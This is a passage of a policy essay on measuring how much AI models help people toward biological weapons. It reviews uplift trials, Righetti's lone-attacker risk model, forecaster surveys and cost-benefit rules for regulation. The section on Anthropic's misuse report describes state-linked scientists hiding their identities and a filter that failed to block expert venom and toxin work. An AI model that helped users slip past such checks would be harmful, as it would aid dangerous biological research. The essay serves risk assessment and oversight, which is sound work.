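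The company reasoned that even a few critical errors would stop a protocol from working in a real laboratory. Anthropic reports that nobody using Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, and that all but two people made at least four critical errors. But an expert working in a laboratory might notice and correct an error, and a written trial cannot test for that. Changing the limit between trials also removes much of the benefit of setting it in advance.

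In the same trial, Mythos Preview attempted the task five times on its own, using software tools. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who were using it. With so few attempts the difference means little, but there is no sign that the biologists' doctorates improved the written result. A novice might therefore obtain a document about as good as an expert's, and the expert's advantage would come later, in carrying out what the document describes.

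The evidence is similar for tasks that call for original ideas. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows, and those with AI scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Using Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5 made no significant difference.

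### Whether AI closes the gap in expertise

If a model could replace expertise, it would matter less whether its user was a novice or an expert. In June 2026, Anthropic tested something close to this with a beneficial task, defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Anthropic reported that two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, and said this suggested that Claude Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

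Six teams are too few to support that conclusion. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance (3/6 × 2/5). More importantly, no team worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the model removed the specialists' advantage on this task or they had little to begin with. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, whereas the teams finished in 16 hours, but nobody tested that estimate.

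When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The exercises suggest that a trained biologist using AI can write a plan in an unfamiliar field that is nearly as good as a specialist's. They are much weaker evidence about beginners, because every team included a biologist with a doctorate.

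Other results suggest that expertise still helps people use the models. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, people with more scientific expertise got more out of the model. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Specialists also noticed that the model had not mentioned a trade-off between resistance genes. But AI can mislead even trained people outside their own field. In a small 2025 trial by Esvelt, graduate-trained biologists who used AI to assess an unfamiliar biological threat did slightly worse than those without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. False statements from the models had misled some of the AI users.

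Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the subjects they knew least about. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own subject. The warning applies to any study that asks users how much AI helped, and it is a good reason to have independent experts grade the work and an even better reason to test it in a laboratory.

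Trained scientists working just outside their field may therefore have more to gain than either novices or leading specialists. They have practical skills and can catch some errors, but they lack specific knowledge that a model can supply. Trials that test only complete beginners, or specialists on tasks they already do well, leave these scientists out.

Decisions about release depend heavily on these small exercises. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons is based mostly on the model's failures of judgement, originality and technical calibration in tests run by people. The automated tests contribute less, so the choice of people matters a great deal.

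### Why nobody has tested experts in a laboratory

OpenAI reported in December 2025 that AI had sped up laboratory work by improving an existing procedure. That tested the model's ideas but did not measure how much more experts could do with it. Measuring that would require a trial comparing experts' laboratory work with and without AI, and it is hard to recruit enough experts. They also vary more than novices do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts, so in a small trial, chance differences between the groups could hide any effect of AI.

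A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each expert with themselves, which removes most of the effect of experience. Each expert would do one harmless task with the internet only and another with AI, and half would start with AI so that practice did not favour either condition. The tasks would need to be well matched in difficulty, and experts who started with AI could carry what they learned from it into the internet-only task.

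Such a trial should also record how long the experts take and whether they need a colleague's help, since both could matter to someone trying to keep a project secret.

### Who has been using AI for worrying research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detailed public account of actual use. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

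Two cases involved research into making viruses more dangerous. This research can help scientists recognise natural threats early, but it also produces knowledge that someone could misuse. In one case, a filter blocked a grant application for work planned at a military research institute. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments. Safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour. The last two cases involved computer-based work on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes.

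All five users were working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects. Their cases show that trained people with access to institutions want to use leading models for this kind of research, and that some will hide their identities to do so. The cases do not show that experts outnumber novices among people who might cause harm, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had detected, and a beginner whose crude request the model refused would be unlikely to make the list. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

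The cases also don't measure uplift, because there was no comparison group and a virologist can write a grant application without AI. Opus 5 took an hour, which suggests a large saving of time on paperwork, but the experiments would still take just as long. Anthropic itself reads the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are interested in its models, not as a sign that an attack aided by Claude is imminent.

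The cases are more informative about safeguards. Anthropic's filter largely didn't block the two projects on venoms and toxins because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. An expert's request can look exactly like medical research, and often it is medical research. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably judge intent in such cases and that the most advanced biological functions should go only to users whose identity and institution the company can check.

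### Which group to test for which decision

An official deciding on a safeguard needs evidence about the people it would affect.

| Decision | Whom to test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the public can use a model without biological restrictions | Novices, and trained people outside their speciality | The model with its safeguards off against the internet only |
| Whether a public model's safeguards work | The same groups | The model with its safeguards on against the internet only |
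| Whether vetted professionals can have a less restricted version | Experts, including some working outside their speciality | The less restricted version against the public one |
| Whether a developer can publish a model's parameters | All of these groups | The model with its safeguards removed against the internet and existing open-weight models |

Testing whether a model helps novices is necessary before public release because anyone can open an account, but it is not enough because those users will include experts. The main flaw in restricting models only when novices succeed is that a developer could keep releasing stronger models as long as novices failed, even if each one gave experts more help.

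When only vetted professionals can use a less restricted model, results for novices are almost irrelevant as long as the vetting works. These professionals already have the public model, so the relevant evidence is how much more they could do with fewer restrictions. That evidence should cover benefits too, since a model that speeds up a dangerous project will probably also speed up vaccine research. Vetting reduces the number of users but cannot guarantee their intentions, and the 2001 anthrax attacks are a reminder that a trusted insider can be the threat.

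In its June release, Anthropic blocked advanced biological research in the public version, Claude Fable 5, but vetted users can apply to use those functions in Claude Mythos 5. To judge whether Anthropic has divided access correctly, officials would need to know how much each version helps a trained biologist, but Anthropic ran most of its human tests on a version with the safeguards removed.

If a government can afford only one new laboratory trial, trained biologists working outside their speciality would be good participants. The task should be harmless and hard enough that most of them fail it without AI. If they also failed with AI, beginners using the same model would be very unlikely to succeed. If they succeeded with AI, officials would have an early warning that the model may help trained users, and a reason to pay for a second trial with novices.

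## How can a trial result be turned into an estimate of harm?

An analyst who wants to turn a trial result into a number of deaths has to combine it with estimates of what the trial did not measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI does this for epidemics caused by a lone attacker. He estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% if AI enabled another 10 in every 100 science graduates to do the laboratory work and helped them write satisfactory plans. The true figures could be roughly ten times higher or lower, largely because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack.

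### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti defines lone attackers as individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that don't spread between people, so he suggests treating its result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

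Two trial results would trigger the scenario. In the first, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. In the second, graduates with AI write plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. That counts as "satisfactory" on the scale from RAND's planning trial, where teams with only web access averaged 3.5.

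The model multiplies six numbers. Where the scenario changes one, the table shows today's figure first.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could do the rest without being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
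| Number who would try in a year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The report's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. The report's summary also gives 33% where the main text gives 26%.

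If 1% of 20 million science graduates could do the laboratory work and 26% of those could do the rest, 52,000 people could carry out an attack today. At a rate of 0.03 attacks per million capable people a year, there would be one attack about every 640 years. With AI, 572,000 people could carry out an attack and each would be twice as likely to try, so there would be one about every 29 years. One attack in five would cause an epidemic.

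Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.16% today and 1.14% with AI. Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range, and reported the middle result. Nine in ten results fell between 0.02% and 1.4% today and between 0.15% and 13% with AI.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Expected deaths are a long-run average, so a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills two million people counts as 2,000 deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die. Righetti values each of the 12,000 additional deaths at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which makes the added loss about $100 billion a year. This estimate excludes illness, lost schooling and damage to the economy.

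The estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are also medians, and a few simulations produced far higher tolls. Cost-benefit calculations normally use the mean, which those few simulations raise. If the results are spread symmetrically around the median on a logarithmic scale, the published ranges imply means about four times as high, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year today and nearly 60,000 with AI. The added loss would then be over $400 billion.

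In the AI scenario, the number of people able to make a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the attacks in today's figures but about a fifth in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for 60%.

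### How much of the answer comes from the trial

The first trial would measure only the change in science graduates' laboratory success. Righetti inferred the other changes in the table. He reasoned that an AI able to teach graduates would also help biologists and people without degrees, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they account for about two-thirds of the increase in risk. Multiplying the central figures in stages gives:

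| What AI changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success in all three groups | 0.69% |
| Laboratory success and willingness to try | 1.14% |

The second trial, on planning, doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that better plans would roughly cancel out the lower natural ability of the people AI brings in.

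The model can also put an upper limit on the added risk that a null result leaves possible. Active Site's data were consistent with AI helping up to seven more novices in every 100 to finish, which is below Righetti's trigger of ten. Adding those seven points to science graduates' laboratory success rate in the model, from 1% to 8%, would raise the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.38% if nothing else changed. This limit is probably too high, because Active Site's tasks were easier than the work in the model.

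Trial participants may also keep going for longer than real attackers would. Righetti assumes, based on past plots and a survey, that only about a third of people who put in one month of effort would last three months, and that 8% would last a year. AI that helped only the most persistent people would add few attackers, however well it performed in a long trial.

### What other forecasters think

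Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to replace his numbers with their own. The experts included Casagrande, who had briefed the White House in 2023. The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The experts' own estimate rose by only 2,000 deaths a year, from 5,000 to 7,000. At $8.75 million a death, that increase is a yearly loss of under $20 billion rather than $100 billion.

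The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates, which may have moved those estimates closer to his. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker support than if they hadn't seen the draft first.

A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters without showing them Righetti's. It asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

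The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now that o3 has passed the test. When the institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, their median answer was still 0.3%. They were not all the same people, but the difference suggests that forecasters react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one. The experts may also have assumed that if AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would be advancing faster in other ways too. In that case, 1.5% is their estimate of the risk in a world of rapid AI progress, and the test score measures only part of that progress.

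The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. That is slightly lower than the estimate for a scenario where a model merely does well on a test, even though the first scenario ought to be far more dangerous.

The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk in this second scenario. The median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers protected their models against users trying to get around the safeguards, the most advanced models had no open-weight versions, and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By that estimate, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or nearly 90%.

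The 1.5% and the 0.4% in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, come from different scenarios, so they do not show that safeguards would reduce the first figure to the second. The 0.4% is also a forecast of how well safeguards would work, made by people who had not tested them. The forecast is still useful to officials because experts who disagree about the size of the danger might agree on what would reduce it.

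### A forecast that could be checked

Nobody can check a forecast of an epidemic in 2028 until the year is over, and even then one year would reveal little about the forecast's accuracy. Forecasts of the Active Site trial's result could be checked sooner. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* how the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

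| Median forecast | Web only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were the furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so their error could also be partly luck, and Parry and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from one trial. But estimates of biological risk depend heavily on specialists' opinions of what novices can do, and these specialists overestimated the web-only success rate by a factor of more than four.

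Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This is a small change for such a surprising result, but the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the trial tested only novices using 2025 models. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's answers, so some may have followed the group.

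The institute also asked the forecasters how a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.7%, about twice the earlier figure. If half of those with AI succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. The forecasters therefore expected risk to rise much more slowly than laboratory success. Risk rises more steeply in Righetti's model, where a gain of 10 percentage points increases it sevenfold, but that model covers only lone attackers. Novices' laboratory skill should have less effect on a total that includes accidents and attacks by states.

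In a post for METR, Righetti argues that the trial was valuable partly because it measured how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline will help officials interpret a gain of, say, 15 points in a later trial. This is a good argument for asking for forecasts before every large trial. Comparing the forecasts with the result shows whose judgement to trust, and forecasters who have said in advance what would change their minds can't easily explain away a result they dislike.

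### Too few attacks to test the estimates

No one can test an estimate of bioterrorism risk the way weather forecasters test theirs, by quickly learning whether it rains on 30% of the days when they predict a 30% chance of rain. The chance of 20 years without an epidemic would be 97% if the true yearly chance of one were 0.15%, and still 82% if it were 1%. Rejecting the 1% figure at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 years without an epidemic, and by then the technology would be very different.

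JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, considered this problem in 2009 for catastrophic terrorist attacks in general. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes its conclusion that nobody can validate a model of events that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Some people had argued that the threat was urgent enough to justify suspending the normal standards for testing scientific claims. According to Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns*, JASON considered that advice misguided.

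Turning a trial result into an estimate of harm is harder for biology than for hacking. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a study in which researchers showed cybersecurity experts tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked them how likely an attacker using that model would be to complete one step of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents. Biosecurity experts have no comparable record, so they have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

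In Righetti's model, the lack of data matters most for intent, meaning how many science graduates would attempt an attack. He estimated about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from past cases, in which roughly two people in 30 years might have made a contagious weapon if they could. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gave 0.1. Surveyed forecasters gave answers from below 0.01 to 100, though Righetti suspected that some had misread the question. He settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

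Because the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in the estimates of intent for all three groups produces a tenfold error in expected deaths. Public records may not narrow the range much, because they miss plots that people abandoned or the police kept quiet. Some specialists told Righetti that attempts involving one toxin were more than 30 times as common in the United States as public reports suggest. Increases in intent and ability also compound. If 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work, expected deaths would stay below 10,000. If instead one in a million able graduates tried each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000.

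The size of an epidemic is almost as hard to estimate. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) explains that very large events are so rare that the data on them are least reliable where accuracy matters most, and that using the wrong statistical model can lead to severe underestimates. Righetti had centuries of natural epidemics to draw on, but the estimates still depend heavily on whether the most extreme ones are counted. Most of his sources implied average tolls of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, which fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are left out.

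### Why estimate at all

Righetti replies to these objections that officials already make these judgements, whether or not they write them down. An official who learns that AI has made ten times as many people capable of an attack, but does nothing because terrorists rarely want to cause epidemics, has assumed a very low figure for intent, while one who restricts the AI model immediately has assumed a higher one. If neither states a number, nobody can tell whether they disagree about intent, laboratory skill or the size of an epidemic. With an explicit model of the risk, a critic can change one number and see how much the estimate changes, and Righetti has published an interactive version for this purpose.

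That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. JASON's objection still applies to anyone who treats 1.0% as a measurement. The number is also easier to quote than its range, so an official may hear only "1.0%" and not realise that Righetti's range runs from 0.15% to 13%.

The estimated proportional increase in risk is more reliable than the estimated level of risk. If Righetti has overestimated intent tenfold in every group, the yearly risk rises from about 0.015% to 0.1%, still a sevenfold increase. Errors in the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, or in the number it would kill, also leave the proportional increase about the same, provided that AI doesn't affect that chance or number. An official could therefore have some confidence that such an AI would multiply the risk from lone attackers several times, but very little idea how many deaths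 that meant. The experts who reviewed the model also expected the risk to rise, though only threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

JASON left room for a more modest approach, linking rare events to more common ones that researchers can study. Righetti does this when he compares bioterrorists with assassins, although the choice of comparison is itself a judgement. Researchers can also test some parts of the model directly, as Active Site did for novices' laboratory skill. No trial can measure intent, but Righetti points out that government agencies may hold private information about it. They could use their records of foiled and abandoned plots to check the model's figure for intent, which outside researchers are least able to estimate.

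## How far should the risk of a rare catastrophe lower the bar?

A very large possible loss can justify a cheap measure even when the claim behind it is probably false. Suppose the claim is that AI would add about $100 billion a year in losses, Righetti's estimate for lone attackers. A measure that would avert a fifth of that loss for $1 billion a year is worth taking if officials are at least 5% confident in the claim. If the measure costs $10 billion a year, they need to be at least 50% confident. Some economists and legal scholars think the bar should fall further when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. Critics reply that such probabilities are too unreliable to use, or that regulation can also cause disasters.

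### The break-even rule

Suppose a measure costs C a year, and the claim has a probability p of being true. If it is true, AI adds an average loss of L a year and the measure averts a share r of it. If it is false, the measure averts nothing, but society still pays C. The expected net benefit of acting is therefore

p × r × L − C,

which is above zero when

p > C ÷ (r × L).

The two possible errors are a false alarm, which wastes C, and a missed threat, which causes a net loss of rL − C. Acting is better when p(rL − C) is larger than (1 − p)C, which simplifies to the same rule.

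With an average yearly loss (L) of $100 billion and a 20% reduction in that loss (r = 0.2), the measure saves $20 billion a year if the claim is true. The bar, meaning the lowest probability of the claim that justifies the measure, is 1 ÷ 20 = 5% if the measure costs $1 billion a year and 10 ÷ 20 = 50% if it costs $10 billion. A measure that costs more than $20 billion a year isn't worth taking even if the claim is certain. The policy costs and the 20% reduction are invented. Because L is a yearly average, it already includes the chance of an attack, and officials should not multiply by that chance again.

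The bar moves a long way with the estimate of L.

| Estimate of the added loss | L, per year | Bar for a $1 billion measure | Bar for a $10 billion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who reviewed Righetti's model | $17.5 billion | 29% | Not worth it at any confidence |
| Righetti's middle estimate | $100 billion | 5% | 50% |
| Rough mean of Righetti's simulations | $400 billion | 1.25% | 12.5% |

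Officials also need less confidence to act on a more alarming claim. Righetti estimates that if AI helped people discover new viruses as well, expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year, from 2,000 today. He values each death at $8.75 million, so the added loss would be about $420 billion, and the $10 billion measure would be worth taking if officials were 12% confident in the claim.

The 5% bar in this example is a probability that the claim is true, and is unrelated to the 5% threshold researchers use for statistical significance. A trial can find no significant effect and still leave the claim fairly likely. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of beginners' odds of success, so it would produce a null result 64% of the time if the doubling were real, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. If an official had thought the doubling 20% likely, a null result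 should lower that estimate only to 0.2 × 0.64 ÷ (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 14%. A doubling would cause a smaller loss than Righetti's scenario, so its bar would be higher than 5%, but the null result alone would not settle whether to regulate.

### When uncertainty makes a difference

Under expected value, only the average of the experts' estimates matters, so disagreement among them is not by itself a reason to act or to wait. If half the experts are sure that a claim is false and the other half give it a 10% chance, the average is 5%, and the case for acting is the same as if everyone had said 5%. Likewise, an even chance of losing $50 billion or $150 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 billion.

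Uncertainty lowers the bar if losses could exceed the most likely figure by much more than they could fall short of it, because that raises the average loss. It can also lower the bar if the harm is irreversible, or if officials choose to give the worst case more weight than its probability alone would give it.

### A long tail raises the average

Suppose L is equally likely to be $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion. Using the average of $370 billion instead of the middle value of $100 billion lowers the bar for a $1 billion measure from 5% to 1.4%. Estimates of biological risk are lopsided in the same way. One in 20 of Righetti's simulations with AI gave more than 305,000 expected deaths a year. Those simulations alone add at least 15,250 to the average (0.05 × 305,000), which is more than his middle estimate of 14,000.

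The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit with what he called the dismal theorem, which he proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have only a limited number of past events from which to estimate how much outcomes vary, so they can never be sure of the true spread. Allowing for a wider spread produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases. Each further loss also hurts more because society has less left. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of having a little more to live on in a disaster becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't produce an answer.

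Putting a finite value on the end of civilisation removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on that value, which no experiment can determine. In one of Weitzman's examples, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. Wellbeing in this model is −1 divided by consumption, measured as a fraction of today's level, so today's wellbeing is −1. The catastrophe is scored as −1,000, which makes the average 0.995 × (−1) + 0.005 × (−1,000) = −5.995. Living for certain on 17% of today's consumption would be equally bad. If the catastrophe were scored as −100 instead, society would give up only 33%.

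William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under very strong assumptions. His paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss is infinitely bad, the world should pay even when the probability of a collision is one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and would treat the loss as extremely but not infinitely bad.

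Nordhaus also checked whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. In a simplified version, it applies only if people's risk aversion, measured on a standard scale, exceeds the tail's exponent by more than one. A higher exponent means a thinner tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found exponents of about 4 for most disasters and 2.4 for the very worst. Even an exponent of 3 would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which he thinks is higher than normal. But these disasters mostly struck one country or region at a time, while others could still trade and send aid, so they may be a poor guide to a pandemic that strikes everywhere at once.

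Nordhaus proposes a more practical test, which is to consider rarer and rarer events and see whether the best policy stops changing. A building code might keep houses 100 metres from a fault line if it considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. If including earthquakes with a 0.1% or 0.01% chance barely changes the distance, the rarest events hardly matter. If the distance settles only slowly, they matter a lot, and if it never settles, no best policy exists.

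Epidemics seem to fall in the middle group. Their death toll can't exceed the world's population, so expected deaths are finite. But the most extreme epidemics still matter, because leaving them out cuts Righetti's average death tolls by roughly 60% to 75%. Ignoring them would therefore raise a 5% bar to between 12% and 20%, which is a large change but not an infinite one, as in the dismal theorem.

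The risk of a rare catastrophe lowers the bar for a measure only if the measure would work against that catastrophe. Nordhaus points out that the worst asteroids have no bearing on policy if no policy could stop them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the loss is $10 billion and a 10% chance that it is $910 billion, for an average of $100 billion. A measure that averts 30% of the smaller loss and none of the larger one saves only $2.7 billion on average. Multiplying the average share of the loss it averts, 27%, by the average loss would give $27 billion, ten times too much. Officials who cite a worst case therefore need to check that the measure would help against capable attackers as well as clumsy ones.

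Weitzman listed biotechnology and pandemics among the few risks to which the theorem might apply, but he thought a biotechnology disaster "extremely unlikely". He was writing mainly about genetically modified crops, and argued that countless mutations have already occurred in nature, so a modified plant is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. This argument is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause harm. He also noted that people have less chance to learn and correct course with biotechnology than with climate change.

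### Harm that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a classic paper by Arrow and Fisher (1974), examines the value of keeping options open. People who preserve a wilderness can still build on it later, but building on it can't be undone. Preserving it therefore has extra value, but only if people may learn more about how much it is worth before they decide whether to build. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

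Publishing an open-weight model is one such commitment. Suppose publication would bring benefits of $1 billion in the first year and $2 billion afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it would cause $2 billion of harm in the first year and $18 billion afterwards. A one-year trial would show whether the model is dangerous. These figures are invented.

| Choice | Expected result, in billions of dollars |
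|---|---|
| Publish now | 3 − 0.1 × 20 = +1.0 |
| Wait a year and publish only if the trial finds no danger | 0.9 × 2 = +1.8 |
| Wait a year without a trial, then publish | 2 − 0.1 × 18 = +0.2 |
| Offer the model now on the developer's own computers and withdraw it if the trial finds danger | 1 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = +2.6 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting for the trial is better still. Without the option to wait, officials should block publication only if the chance of danger is above 15% (3 ÷ 20). A one-year wait for the trial is worthwhile above 5.6%, the point at which 2(1 − p) equals 3 − 20p. In this example, irreversibility lowers the bar for a temporary delay by almost two-thirds, but only because the trial will provide evidence. A real trial would seldom settle the question, so the benefit of waiting would usually be smaller.

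The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turns this idea into a rule for governments in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. The last row of the table is such an option, since the public gets the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. The death of a patient waiting for a delayed medicine is as permanent as a death from an engineered disease. A more useful question is which choice would remove later options.

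Rules can remove choices too. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, and Weitzman makes the same point about huge investments in clean energy that might prove partly unnecessary. A strict rule on biological AI could lead researchers to leave the field, and companies that have adapted to the rule might lobby to keep it because it deters new competitors.

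Recent American rules have been easier to undo than the publication of a model. The Commerce Department lifted its 2026 restriction on Claude Fable, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. An act of Congress would be harder to repeal, though legislators can set it to expire unless they renew it. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for short delays before publication, but gives much less support to permanent restrictions on models that a developer can withdraw.

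### Extra weight for the worst case

Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. The second is that politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future. The third is the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't.

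The first two grounds justify lowering the bar only to where the break-even rule sets it, because they correct mistakes. An official who underestimates a catastrophe, or puts off a worthwhile measure until after an election, has set the bar higher than that.

The third can lower the bar further. When nobody can assign probabilities, some theorists recommend choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A milder approach is to count catastrophic losses at more than their dollar value. If officials count each dollar of L as two, the bar for the $1 billion measure falls from 5% to 2.5%. People do something similar when they buy insurance, since they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back. Sunstein notes in *The Paralyzing Principle* that governments also spend heavily against terrorism, even though the probability of an attack may be low.

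How much extra weight to give a rare catastrophe is a value judgement that no trial can settle. If officials state that judgement openly, critics can see whether a decision rests on the evidence or on an aversion to disaster. Officials who have already used the mean of a long-tailed distribution should avoid counting the worst case twice, since the mean already includes it.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A principle that forbids risky choices therefore forbids all of them.

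### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to putting a number on p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory. Asteroid forecasters can do both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI can do neither, so they rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records.

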